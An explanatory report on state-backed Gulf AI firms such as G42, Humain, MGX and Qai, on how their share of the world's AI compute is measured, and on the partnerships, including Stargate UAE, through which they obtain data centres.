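# State-Backed AI Firms and Control of Frontier-Scale Compute

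## State-backed AI firms and the compute they seek

A state-backed AI firm is a company that a government owns, funds or steers, and that develops AI or builds and finances the infrastructure for it. The best-known examples are in the Gulf: G42 and MGX in the United Arab Emirates, Humain in Saudi Arabia and, since December 2025, Qai in Qatar. These firms are trying to acquire very large amounts of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of the chips they want are American designs, and the US government sets the conditions for exporting them. The firms get these chips through agreements with American chipmakers, AI developers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing capacity).

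The deals matter beyond the region because of their size. Frontier-scale compute is enough to train models as capable as the best in the world at the time, or to offer such models to a wide public. So far the companies with that much compute have been private, and most have been American. Some critics fear what an unelected government could do with its own supply of advanced AI. Defenders see oil states buying a place in a new industry from sellers who want the money. A third group thinks the focus on the Gulf is a distraction, since a few American companies hold far more compute than any Gulf state.

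### What an AI data center contains

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first sold for video games. A GPU does many multiplications at once, and running an AI model consists largely of multiplication. Technicians mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and connect the racks with a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job. The rest of the site keeps the chips running. It includes a grid connection or a power plant, transformers, batteries and backup generators, as well as a cooling system, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

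People measure the size of such a site in chips or in megawatts. The number of chips roughly indicates how much computing the site can do. Export licenses, which are government permits to ship a controlled item to a named buyer abroad, also tend to count chips, because chips are what cross the border. Megawatts measure the electricity supply. A developer planning for 2030 cannot know which chips will be on sale by then, but does know how big a grid connection to request, and power is often the hardest part to get. Announcements therefore tend to use megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts), and anyone comparing them with permits has to convert.

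One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation at issue in the 2025 deals, needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a gigawatt can power about half a million of them. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reprints a statement by Humain's owners that gives a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030, enough for about 1.5 million Blackwells. In 2025, the US government authorized Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Running 35,000 chips takes about 70 megawatts, a little over 2% of Humain's target. The scale was much smaller in 2020, when G42 bought Khazna, its data center subsidiary, which then had three sites totaling 40 megawatts.

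Power figures convert only roughly into computing capacity. Some developers quote the power that reaches the computers, and others quote the power for the whole site. Newer chips draw more electricity but do more work with each unit of it, so a megawatt in 2030 will support more computing than a megawatt does now. Chip counts are also hard to compare because chips differ widely. Middle East AI News reported in *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* that Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had a data center with 19,000 chips from the American company Groq. These can't be compared one for one with the 35,000 chips that Washington allowed the whole kingdom in 2025. Groq's first chips carry about 230 megabytes of memory each, against 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's older H100, and it takes hundreds of them to serve one large model.

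### Training and inference

Training, one of the two main uses of compute, builds a model. The developer runs the model over enormous quantities of text and other data, measures its errors, adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce those errors, and repeats. The chips have to exchange their adjustments constantly, so they need to be in one place, or in a few places with very fast links. A training run for a leading model can use tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months.

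Inference is the running of a finished model for its users. Answering one request may take a handful of chips a few seconds, and because requests are independent, the owner can spread the work over many sites. A site close to the users gives slightly faster replies, which is part of the Gulf's pitch to customers in South Asia and Africa. The total compute needed grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each task, and a popular service can use more compute over its lifetime than training the model did.

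The difference between training and inference matters for judging deals because the same GPUs can generally do both. Groq's chips are an exception, since the company designed them for inference. With ordinary GPUs, a promise that a site is "for inference" describes its planned use. How much the site is physically limited to inference depends mainly on the network between the racks and the number of chips. The two uses are also harder to distinguish because modern training itself involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer rewards the good ones, so much of the computing in a training run now goes to producing answers, as it would for a customer.

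### Three tests for a state-backed firm

Who owns, chairs, and funds a company helps show whether a government backs it. Any one of these facts can mislead on its own, because a state can hold shares in a company without interfering in its management, and a ruler's brother can run a company in which the state officially has only a minority stake.

Humain is clearly state-backed. On November 1, 2026, its two shareholders announced that Aramco had acquired 49% of the company, while the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, kept 51%. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) gives the same split. The state also owns most of Aramco, so it still controls Humain after the sale. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs PIF, launched Humain in May 2025 and became its chairman. Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus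 AI, computing and digital assets, according to the joint statement that Abdel Azim reprints. The cash would cover only a small part of Humain's 3 gigawatts of data centers, which would cost well over $100 billion at current prices, including the chips. Humain will have to raise most of the capital elsewhere, and whoever supplies it will want some influence in return.

G42 is harder to classify. It is a private company in Abu Dhabi, founded in 2018, so no stock exchange filing for the group shows how much each shareholder owns. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, took a stake in 2020. Mubadala's chief executive and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department both sit on G42's board. G42 also has American investors. The private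 equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 for a minority stake and a board seat, filled by its president, Brad Smith. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

G42's ownership alone leaves room to debate whether it is state-backed, but its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) places sovereign wealth, AI investment, national security and ties with the United States in his portfolio. Selling minority stakes to Americans would not change his dual role.

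MGX has the same chairman. The government of Abu Dhabi set it up in March 2024 to invest in AI, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. It mainly buys stakes in chip companies, data centers and AI developers, and leaves the daily running of the machines to others. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports a $49 billion fund that MGX raised in 2026 from investors in the region and beyond, and a target of more than $100 billion in assets. MGX can now direct a good deal of money that is not Abu Dhabi's, which gives the state more influence than its own capital would.

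Qai is the newest of the four. *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, a statement from Qatar's Government Communications Office, describes it as a subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund, that will "develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure" at home and abroad. The statement names Abdulla Al Misnad as chairman but mentions no government post for him, so Qai's ownership is better evidence of state backing than its chairman is. Through a joint venture with the investment company Brookfield, Qai plans an AI infrastructure project on the estate of Drax, a power station in the north of England, according to The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026). A state-backed firm may therefore have compute abroad, and compute in its home country may belong to others.

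All four firms therefore meet the tests for being state-backed, though for different reasons. Effective control of a data center is the practical power to decide what its chips do or to stop them. It depends on leases, software and licenses as well as shares, so the tests do not establish who controls a particular data center.

### What the governments want

In nearly every official account, income is the first reason for backing these firms. Kamel (2025), in *Qatar establishes AI company as Gulf positions itself as tech hub*, attributes Qai's founding to the Gulf-wide effort to diversify away from oil. A country with cheap gas and sunlight can use them to power data centres and sell the computing abroad for more than the fuel would fetch. Aramco expects its stake in Humain to bring revenue growth and "attractive margins", and also plans to use Humain's services in its own oil and gas operations.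 Oil can be left in the ground until prices rise, but idle GPUs lose much of their value within a few years, so the plan works only if customers keep them busy.

Many of those customers would have to be foreign, because Saudi Arabia's roughly 35 million people seem unlikely to use 3 gigawatts of capacity on their own. At Humain's launch, the Public Investment Fund (2025) presented the company as a regional and global hub for energy, healthcare, manufacturing and finance, and Humain's owners said in a November 2026 statement that it would become one of the world's leading exporters of AI. G42 has also sought business abroad, with a framework agreement for data centers in Vietnam and a plan for a national supercomputer in India, both from February 2026.

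Governments also want some of the compute for themselves. Al Misnad told Qatar News Agency, the state news agency, that AI would speed up decisions in both the public sector and private business (*Company's Launch a Strategic Step for AI in Qatar*, 2025). The UAE's central bank has turned to a G42 subsidiary for a cloud service for the country's financial sector, which keeps sensitive records with a domestic company. Officials are also fairly open about seeking international standing, and Al Misnad's stated aims for Qai include Qatar's "competitiveness on the international stage".

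Security may matter as much as money, though it is the motive press releases mention least. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that on July 10, 2026 the United States loosened controls on exports of AI chips, military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft to the UAE in a single decision. Freifeld placed the change in the context of the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. For a small, rich country within missile range of a hostile neighbor, a campus full of American machines gives Washington another reason to care what happens there, which is worth paying for even if it isn't written into a contract.

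### What the Americans want

American AI companies go to the Gulf for money, power, land and speed, while chipmakers go to sell chips. Training and serving leading models now costs more than most AI developers earn, and sovereign wealth funds are among the few investors that can invest enough and wait years for a return. Kamel names OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies seeking the Gulf's investment and affordable energy. Desert land is cheap, but speed probably matters more. A developer in the United States may have to deal separately with a utility, a county board, a state regulator and the neighbors. In Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, a few officials control the fund, the power company and the land, and can settle a site in one negotiation if they want to.

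Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes closer US cooperation with the UAE, Qatar and Israel as part of the Trump administration's effort to reduce China's edge in technology. The reasoning is that the Gulf states will build data centers anyway, and that using American chips in them will keep Chinese chips out. Until 2025, the US government blocked most large chip sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China.

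### The question to ask of any deal

For each of these agreements, a reader needs to know how much compute is involved, who controls it, what it will be used for, and who holds a veto over it. For the agreement with Qatar of November 23, 2026, the official announcement gives only an upper limit on the amount, and Qatar may buy less. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI" is the department's abbreviation for "super intelligence") reports a ceiling on exports of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, or about 600 megawatts if they are Blackwells.

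Control of the chips is less clear. Up to 100,000 are for Qai, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar "operated by U.S. companies". A Dow Jones report of the same deal, carried by Morningstar, describes these data centers as owned by American companies. Operation and ownership can differ, since an American company can operate machines in a building that a Qatari landlord owns. The announcement gives no split between training and inference and names no customers.

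The U.S. Commerce Department can veto further shipments because it authorizes the exports. It also attaches conditions on physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces American export rules, is to monitor compliance. It is less clear whether Washington could also stop a chip already running in Doha, where the Qatari state has authority over the land under the building and its electricity supply.

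## Measuring a firm's share of the world's AI compute

A firm's share of the world's AI compute is the computing capacity it has running on a given date, divided by all the capacity running in the world on that date. Measuring it accurately requires putting both numbers in the same unit, excluding machines that have only been announced, and estimating the error in each number. A 2025 ranking made without some of these steps listed the UAE as having almost fifty times more compute than its chips could have supplied.

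### Converting chips and megawatts

Because chips differ so widely, analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, publishes a database called *AI Chip Sales*. It calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. 8-bit arithmetic is a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely.

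An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, as 2.53 H100s and groups the newer GB300 with it. That grouping is reasonable here because Nvidia improved the GB300's memory and 4-bit arithmetic but left its 8-bit speed about the same.

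Figures in megawatts also need to be converted to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI allows about 1.45 kilowatts for each H100 and 2.09 for each GB200, so a megawatt of computing equipment can run about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200s (1,210 H100-equivalents). Epoch's *AI data centers* puts the power of a whole site 20% to 50% above that of its computing equipment, so a figure for a whole site has to be reduced before it is converted.

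H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed, so two fleets with the same total can perform quite differently if one has faster memory or a better network. The choice of unit can also change a country's share substantially. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of regional shares, uses Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts and puts China at around 11%. China's share is higher in gigawatts because its chips do less computing per unit of electricity. A share in gigawatts is useful for planning a power grid, but it overstates how much AI the owner of inefficient chips can train or serve.

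### Counting only what is running

Before a chip does any work, a government licenses its export, a firm orders it, the chipmaker delivers it, technicians install it, and someone switches it on. The same chip can appear in the news at several of these steps, and at each step some chips are delayed or never reach the next. Even sales figures run ahead of use, because Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else.

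The delay between a chip's sale and its operation also affects the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running at that date if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI chips, is the only large company to have said much about its delay. It reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year.

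Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi meant for OpenAI, shows how far a site's announced compute can exceed its operating compute. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, 2026, projects about 2 million H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028 and gives its current compute as zero. Epoch expects the first two buildings to open in December 2026 with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents (100,000 Blackwells). The zero is also partly a guess, because Epoch's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, when the two buildings were partly complete, and Epoch estimated the opening date by comparing them with a similar project in Ajman that ran more than a year late. Until somebody confirms that the buildings are working, a careful analyst would list them separately from operating compute.

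### Estimating who owns the world's chips

Researchers have estimated the world's total AI compute in two ways, by counting machines and by counting sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used the first method. It drew on company announcements, public lists and web searches to record the chips, owner and location of about 500 AI supercomputers. Its country totals include only systems in operation. In March 2025 these totals were 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. By the paper's main measure, speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%.

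This method has the advantage of tying compute to a place, but Pilz and colleagues found only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the true national totals are probably five to ten times higher. The percentages are accurate only if the missing machines are distributed like the ones they found, and the gaps are uneven. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) reports that the same dataset covers 43% of Meta's compute, less than 4% of Google's own chips and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data and think they are sound, but they declined to rank individual companies.

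To compare companies, Epoch AI starts from the chipmakers' accounts. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and says a fair amount about which chips are selling. Epoch AI divides the revenue from each type of chip by that chip's average price to estimate how many were sold.

Assigning chips to buyers is harder, since Nvidia seldom names its customers. It has said that large cloud providers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have published estimates of how that half is split among them. The research firm Omdia, for instance, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's main AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch combines these estimates and compares them with each company's capital spending on buildings and equipment. Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that percentage had stayed the same in 2025,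 chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending even though Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch found that implausible and raised its estimate for Meta to about 13%.

The estimate also needs a correction for discounts, because hyperscalers pay less per chip than other buyers. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price would suggest. With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

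Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are simpler to assign, because until the end of 2025 each company kept its own chips. This is no longer true of Google, since Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026.

None of these inputs is exact, so Epoch runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. It reports the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results. For most types of chip, that range runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times the median.

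Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. They own a smaller share of Nvidia's chips, around 60%, and much of the difference comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of those are TPUs. CoreWeave, with about 850,000, probably ranks sixth.

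### Why state-backed firms disappear into "Other"

No Gulf firm appears in these results. Epoch gives separate estimates for the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese customers as a group, and puts nearly everyone else in a category labeled "Other". Part of the reason is a lack of data. CoreWeave is publicly traded and publishes its power capacity every quarter, while G42 is private and doesn't publish comparable figures.

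Nvidia's revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI" made up 15% of its data center revenue in 2025, but this share is not a reliable measure of state-backed firms' compute. "Sovereign AI" is a marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States support, and companies own most of them. Nvidia has also said that the revenue came mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Treating the 15% as the compute of state-backed firms would count many ordinary cloud companies and might leave out most of the Gulf.

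MGX's share would be hard to measure even with perfect data, because Epoch AI informally assigns compute to the company that seems to control it. Epoch says that outside investors may own part of what it lists under a technology company's name. A stake in a data center, the kind of asset MGX buys, would normally be listed under another company. Epoch also covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so the 19,000 Groq chips in Aramco's data center would be left out of both the firm's total and the world's.

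Epoch's "Other" category puts a ceiling on the combined share of state-backed firms. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that roughly a quarter of them belong to owners it does not list. That is a little over 3 million, or about a sixth of the world's AI compute. Dozens of small cloud companies probably own most of it, and Tesla and the American national laboratories own some. Smuggling reduces the remainder further. Epoch thinks that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies whose purchases would otherwise fall under "Other". State-backed firms can own only what remains, so their combined share at the end of 2025 can hardly have been more than a few percent.

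To estimate a single firm's compute, an analyst has to add it up site by site, using export licenses, company statements and satellite images.

### Owners and users

The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

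| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI |

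OpenAI was probably the world's largest user of AI compute, but it owned almost none of the chips it used. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its AI laboratory used perhaps a third of them. Google rents a large part of its fleet to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses another part for search and advertising. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's operating compute if 16 million were running.

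The ranges are wide because developers seldom disclose their chips. OpenAI has come closest by publishing its total power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute by dividing that power among the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. Epoch gives a 90% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment. If it covers the whole of each site, OpenAI's compute could be not much above 1 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, comes to 1.64 million, which supports the higher, equipment-only estimate. Anthropic's total is less certain because it relies largely on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors.

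Both tables are useful, but adding them together would count a chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents twice. The two can also give opposite impressions of a Gulf deal. When Stargate UAE opens, its chips will probably increase G42's share of the world's compute as an owner and OpenAI's share as a user by the same amount. Someone worried about what Abu Dhabi could do with its own AI and someone worried about OpenAI's size could both cite these 253,000 H100-equivalents.

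### What 35,000 chips come to

In November 2025, Washington approved 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip, each firm's allowance equals about 89,000 H100s.

If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, the total is 20 million. This matches Epoch's figure for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch derived Google's percentage from the same sales estimates, so the match checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence. Dividing 89,000 by 20 million gives a share of 0.44%.

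The result is fairly robust. The share would lie between 0.3% and 0.7% if the world total were wrong by as much as Epoch's estimates for single types of chip often are. It would also be about 0.7% if the denominator included only operating chips, using the longest delay Epoch considers. The two firms' allowances together equal just under 1% of the chips sold.

Some of these choices overstate the firms' share. The calculation divides chips that Washington had only just approved by the world total for the end of 2025, when few if any of them can have been running. The total has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, the total would rise from 20 million to about 52 million by the end of 2026, and the same 35,000 chips would be less than 0.2% of it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million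 H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, which is the equivalent of G42's whole allowance about every four days.

The 0.4% figure is the share that one license would add if G42 bought every chip and turned them all on. It is not G42's total share, because G42 already had other chips, and no public source gives their number.

A firm with a small share of the world's compute can still train large models. Epoch estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of that for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, so 89,000 should be enough for a couple. But 89,000 is about a seventh of what xAI used in late 2025, and xAI had the least compute of the five developers in the table. On these numbers, the November 2025 approvals gave neither Gulf firm frontier-scale compute. The later, larger permits need a separate calculation, with a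 denominator for the year in which the chips will run.

### How the UAE got 23 million H100-equivalents

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the Texas data center company TRG Datacenters, gives a very different picture. It puts the UAE second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, behind the United States with 39.7 million and far ahead of China with 400,000. In August 2025, Combs's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* reported the ranking as a sign that the Gulf's ambitions were starting to succeed.

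The UAE's figure cannot be right as a measure of existing compute, because it is larger than the whole world's stock of AI chips at the end of that year. TRG also says that the country has 188,000 AI chips. Each would have to equal 123 H100s, when the best chips on the market equaled about two and a half. If all 188,000 had been Blackwells, they would have come to about 476,000 H100-equivalents.

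In TRG's other rows, dividing compute by chips gives 133 H100-equivalents per chip for Saudi Arabia, which is impossible, like the UAE's figure. The result is 2.4 each for France and India and 0.6 for China, which real chips can reach. The error, whatever its cause, is largest for countries with few chips and very large plans.

The likely cause is that TRG counted data centers that had not been built yet. It took its numbers from 746 entries in Epoch AI's dataset of chip clusters, which grew out of the work by Pilz and colleagues. The dataset includes planned clusters and labels them as such. The number of chips at a planned site is often unknown, so Epoch sometimes estimates the site's computing speed from its power supply. For sites several years away, it assumes that the work chips do per watt will keep growing by 26% a year. A planned campus can therefore add millions of H100-equivalents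 to a country's total without adding to its count of chips.

The UAE's numbers fit this explanation. TRG lists 6,400 megawatts for the country, but 188,000 Blackwells would need fewer than 400. A 5,000-megawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the UAE and the United States announced in May 2025, would account for most of the rest. TRG's figures also imply about 3,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt, three times what a GB200 delivers. At Epoch's assumed rate of improvement, chips would take four to five years to reach that level. This remains an inference because TRG does not separate planned from operating sites, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the chips, the power and the efficiency.

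The error was still appearing in 2026, when Voronoi, a data graphics website, stated that the ten leading countries "collectively operate" 496 clusters with the power of 79 million H100s. Those figures are the sums of TRG's ten rows, but TRG's list was mostly plans, not running machines. The total is about four times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

Newer figures for whole countries are scarce. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not show where the chips are, and American hyperscalers often build abroad. Pilz and colleagues' count from March 2025 is therefore still the better guide to national shares, although it is old for such a fast-growing field. More recent evidence comes from tracking individual sites with satellite images and permits. In September 2026 Epoch was tracking 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and by late November it was tracking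 96. The five largest by compute are all in the United States, led by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The foreign sites Epoch highlights are in Malaysia.

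## How state-backed firms obtain data centers through partnerships

G42, MGX, Humain and Qai rarely take on a very large AI site alone. They share the work with American companies and other investors, so one company may pay for the building while others own the chips, run the machines or use the computing time. Contracts set these roles, and public announcements seldom name a company for every one. Satellite images can show that a data center in Abu Dhabi has a roof and a cooling plant, but not who paid for it or who may use its chips.

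The building and the chips are separate purchases, and the chips usually cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will cost $7.6 billion including chips, or $38 million per megawatt. As a rule of thumb, the building with its power and cooling equipment accounts for $10 million to $15 million of the cost per megawatt. A building can earn rent for decades, while the chips must earn back their cost within a few years. A fund that wants steady income may therefore prefer to own only the building, but a government that wants its own AI needs a claim on the chips.

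### Contracts and memoranda

A binding contract obliges each side to do something, such as deliver 100 megawatts by a certain date or pay rent for 15 years. If one side fails, the other can claim damages. A memorandum of understanding usually records only what the parties hope to do. A framework agreement falls between the two. It may set prices and procedures for future orders without obliging anyone to place one.

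The Gulf announcements of 2025 mixed orders, plans and non-binding memoranda. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Humain's agreements from President Trump's visit that May, including an order for 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a plan for 500 megawatts of equipment from the chipmaker AMD, and a non-binding memorandum with Qualcomm, another American chip designer. Headlines tended to add them together, although an order that specifies a chip model and quantity is much firmer than a memorandum.

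An announcement's wording helps distinguish a binding contract from a memorandum. "Plans to invest" creates no obligation, and "up to 50 megawatts" sets a maximum but no minimum. Better evidence of a binding contract comes from outside the announcement, such as a bank loan against the contract, a payment between the partners, or a publicly traded partner's report of the obligation to its shareholders. Memoranda also tend to lapse without an announcement, since neither side gains much from publicizing that the deal did not go ahead.

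### Building a campus for American companies

Stargate UAE is the largest project in which a state-backed firm builds for an American AI developer. G42 will build the 1-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the UAE president's official site, mohamedbinzayed.ae. Cisco provides network equipment and security, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. G42 pays for the buildings' construction, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).

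G42's subsidiary Khazna builds the data centers and operates mainly as a landlord. It finds land and power, puts up the building, and rents space to companies that install their own servers or have someone else install them. Patel and colleagues described very large Khazna campuses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai and a search for new sites that included a 100-megawatt project in Turkey. In 2025, MGX and the American firm Silver Lake bought 40% of Khazna from e&, the Emirati telecom group, for about $2.2 billion. Rent from an American tenant therefore benefits both of Abu Dhabi's main AI companies, G42 and MGX, as well as Silver Lake.

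The owner of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own them and OpenAI will use them, but says Oracle may buy some. At OpenAI's first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings, and Oracle installs the chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI. If Abu Dhabi followed the same pattern, G42 would rent out the buildings and own no chips there. If Epoch is right, G42 will invest more and risk its chips becoming obsolete before the rent has covered their cost.

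In May 2025, Patel and colleagues reported a quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, with 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies. G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, almost exactly the number needed for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. G42 could therefore use a full year's share on machines that serve OpenAI, so a limit on how many chips a state-backed firm owns does not determine how many it can use.

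OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives no rent, contract length or minimum purchase, but it says that the UAE offers in return an investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centers in the United States. The UAE is also to be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". IEEE ComSoc reported this as free access to an enhanced version, but OpenAI's text mentions no price. Some of the computing may serve the UAE itself. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described the finished cluster as large enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, though the published terms do not reserve any computing capacity for them.

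Stargate UAE is one part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42 leads a consortium with American partners for the whole campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), but when the project began, the partners had settled the details of only the first 200 megawatts. By October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip designers AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Talks are weaker evidence than a memorandum, and some of these companies would mainly supply chips, so the 4 gigawatts beyond Stargate UAE are best treated as space for which G42 is still seeking tenants.

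The plan for that space has probably changed. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, cited four people who expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection against missiles and drones. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. In December 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

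Dispersal would affect what G42 can sell, because scattered sites suit inference, or several smaller tenants with separate contracts, better than one large training run. The public terms also leave open who bears the loss if an attack shuts a building. In many leases, the landlord insures the building and the rent stops while the tenant can't use it. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered.

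### Taking investment from a cloud provider

Microsoft's arrangement with G42 began with a $1.5 billion purchase of shares. Microsoft (2024) also announced that the two companies would sell AI services on Azure, its cloud platform, across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and would support a $1 billion fund for training software developers. The deal gave G42 capital and Microsoft a local partner with close ties to the government.

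Most of Microsoft's spending in the UAE has gone elsewhere. In November 2025 Microsoft published a breakdown of the $15.2 billion it expects to invest and spend there from 2023 to 2029.

| Purpose | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | $1.5 billion | none listed |
| Data centers and other capital spending | more than $4.6 billion | more than $5.5 billion |
| Local operating expenses and cost of goods sold | more than $1.2 billion | almost $2.4 billion |

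Only about a tenth of the $15.2 billion total, or $1.5 billion, is an investment in the state-backed firm G42. Two-thirds is capital spending on Microsoft's own AI and cloud infrastructure, and almost a quarter is the cost of doing business in the country. G42 also earns money from Microsoft as a customer, its biggest according to Patel and colleagues, but Microsoft's breakdown does not show how much of the spending reaches G42 as rent.

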